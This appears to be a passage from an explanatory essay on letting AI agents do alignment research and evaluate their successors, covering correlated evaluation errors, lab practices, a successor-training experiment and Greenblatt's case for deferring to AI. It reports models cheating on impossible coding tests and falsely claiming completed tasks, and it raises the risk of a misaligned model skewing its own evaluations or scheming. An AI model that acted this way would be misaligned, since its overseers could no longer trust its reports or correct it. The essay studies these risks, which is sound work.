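Each individual test is equally good in both rows, but the final risk differs by a factor of about 300. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when agents do the research, because copies of a model share their weights and training data. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, and training them to satisfy reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. These problems can occur even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

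In most sciences, later experiments would correct such errors. Physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. But if a misaligned successor is approved by mistake, there may not be time to correct the error, because the model could already be in use, including as a researcher that assesses the next model.

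### What the laboratories do

At the AI companies, people still decide which model comes next, but models do much of the work that informs the decision. According to the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, staff under time pressure used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges the risk that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tests meant to measure it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment can also rely on surveys of research staff, which include human judgement but give little information about how each person reached an opinion.

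A model's own account of such work is worth checking. According to company figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but a faulty evaluation may look much like one to the agent that has to fix it.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to a model preparing its own successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version scored 72%.

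In this experiment, Sonnet 5 proposed the training data, but an automated audit scored the results, and people had chosen what the audit measures. The experiment is impressive for its cost, but the 65% may be somewhat inflated because the search used the same audit to pick the winner. The audit also covers only those ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

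The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also left the final decision to people. It set two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical", in areas that included AI self-improvement. A model that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reached Critical also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommended which safeguards were necessary, and OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the group's advice.

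A model that writes a company's code and helps to evaluate other models can affect the next generation before any customer has seen it, so reviewing it before staff start using it may be more important than reviewing it before release. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, makes it easier to look for shared flaws in the evidence, because it has to state how the conclusion depends on each piece. Somebody still has to judge how strongly those pieces are correlated.

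### Whether to let AI systems decide

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks people will eventually have to hand over most of this work. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, he argues that it will become uncompetitive to check every decision of very capable systems, and at some point impossible to control them. By deferring he means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic choices. He sets demanding conditions:

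- The systems are not scheming, that is, covertly pursuing aims of their own.
- They work faithfully and competently even on confusing, open-ended problems where nobody can check the result.
- They remain open to correction by some group of people, and pass this property on to their successors.
- They are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and no smarter than the best human experts.

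The last condition is there because less capable systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

The systems do not have to be perfectly aligned at the start. Greenblatt hopes for a "basin of good deference", in which systems that are good enough make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves. Whether errors shrink or grow matters more than their initial size. If each generation removes a fifth of the remaining misalignment, about 11% is left after ten generations. If each generation instead adds a tenth, the misalignment grows to about 2.6 times the original amount. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach.

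He puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks successfully at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as a month. An evaluator would have to establish that the start was good, since the estimate depends on it. His essay mostly sets aside scheming and the problem of models that behave differently in tests. He says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks, and he would much prefer more time.

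Bowkis and colleagues do not dispute that agents will take over more research, but they doubt that anyone can yet tell whether Greenblatt's second condition holds. Human approval is an unreliable training signal for tasks that people judge badly. They suggest that developers could either train agents on tasks they can check and predict how well the skill carries over to other tasks, or break hard judgements into parts that people can supervise. Both approaches need further research, and the second still lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence.

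The same weakness limits the case for keeping people in the decision. A reviewer who cannot follow the argument for a successor adds little by approving it, and agents trained to satisfy reviewers will tend to leave the errors that reviewers overlook. But people's mistakes are probably less correlated with a model's than those of another copy of it, and people can refuse an irreversible step. Greenblatt's idea of partial deference uses both advantages for now. AI systems take over the tasks on which they have earned trust, while people keep others, such as strategic decisions.

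How long people should keep final approval depends on how many errors they catch and how much risk the delay adds. Suppose an automatic gate has a 5% chance of approving a dangerous successor, and a month of human review reduces this to 3%. If a month's delay adds a 1% risk from less careful competitors, the review is worth it. If the review reduces the chance only to 4.5%, it is not. There is little evidence about whether 3% or 4.5% is more realistic. The 77% in *TASTE* measures how often experts agree with each other about short proposals, and it could be just as high if they were all wrong about the same proposals.
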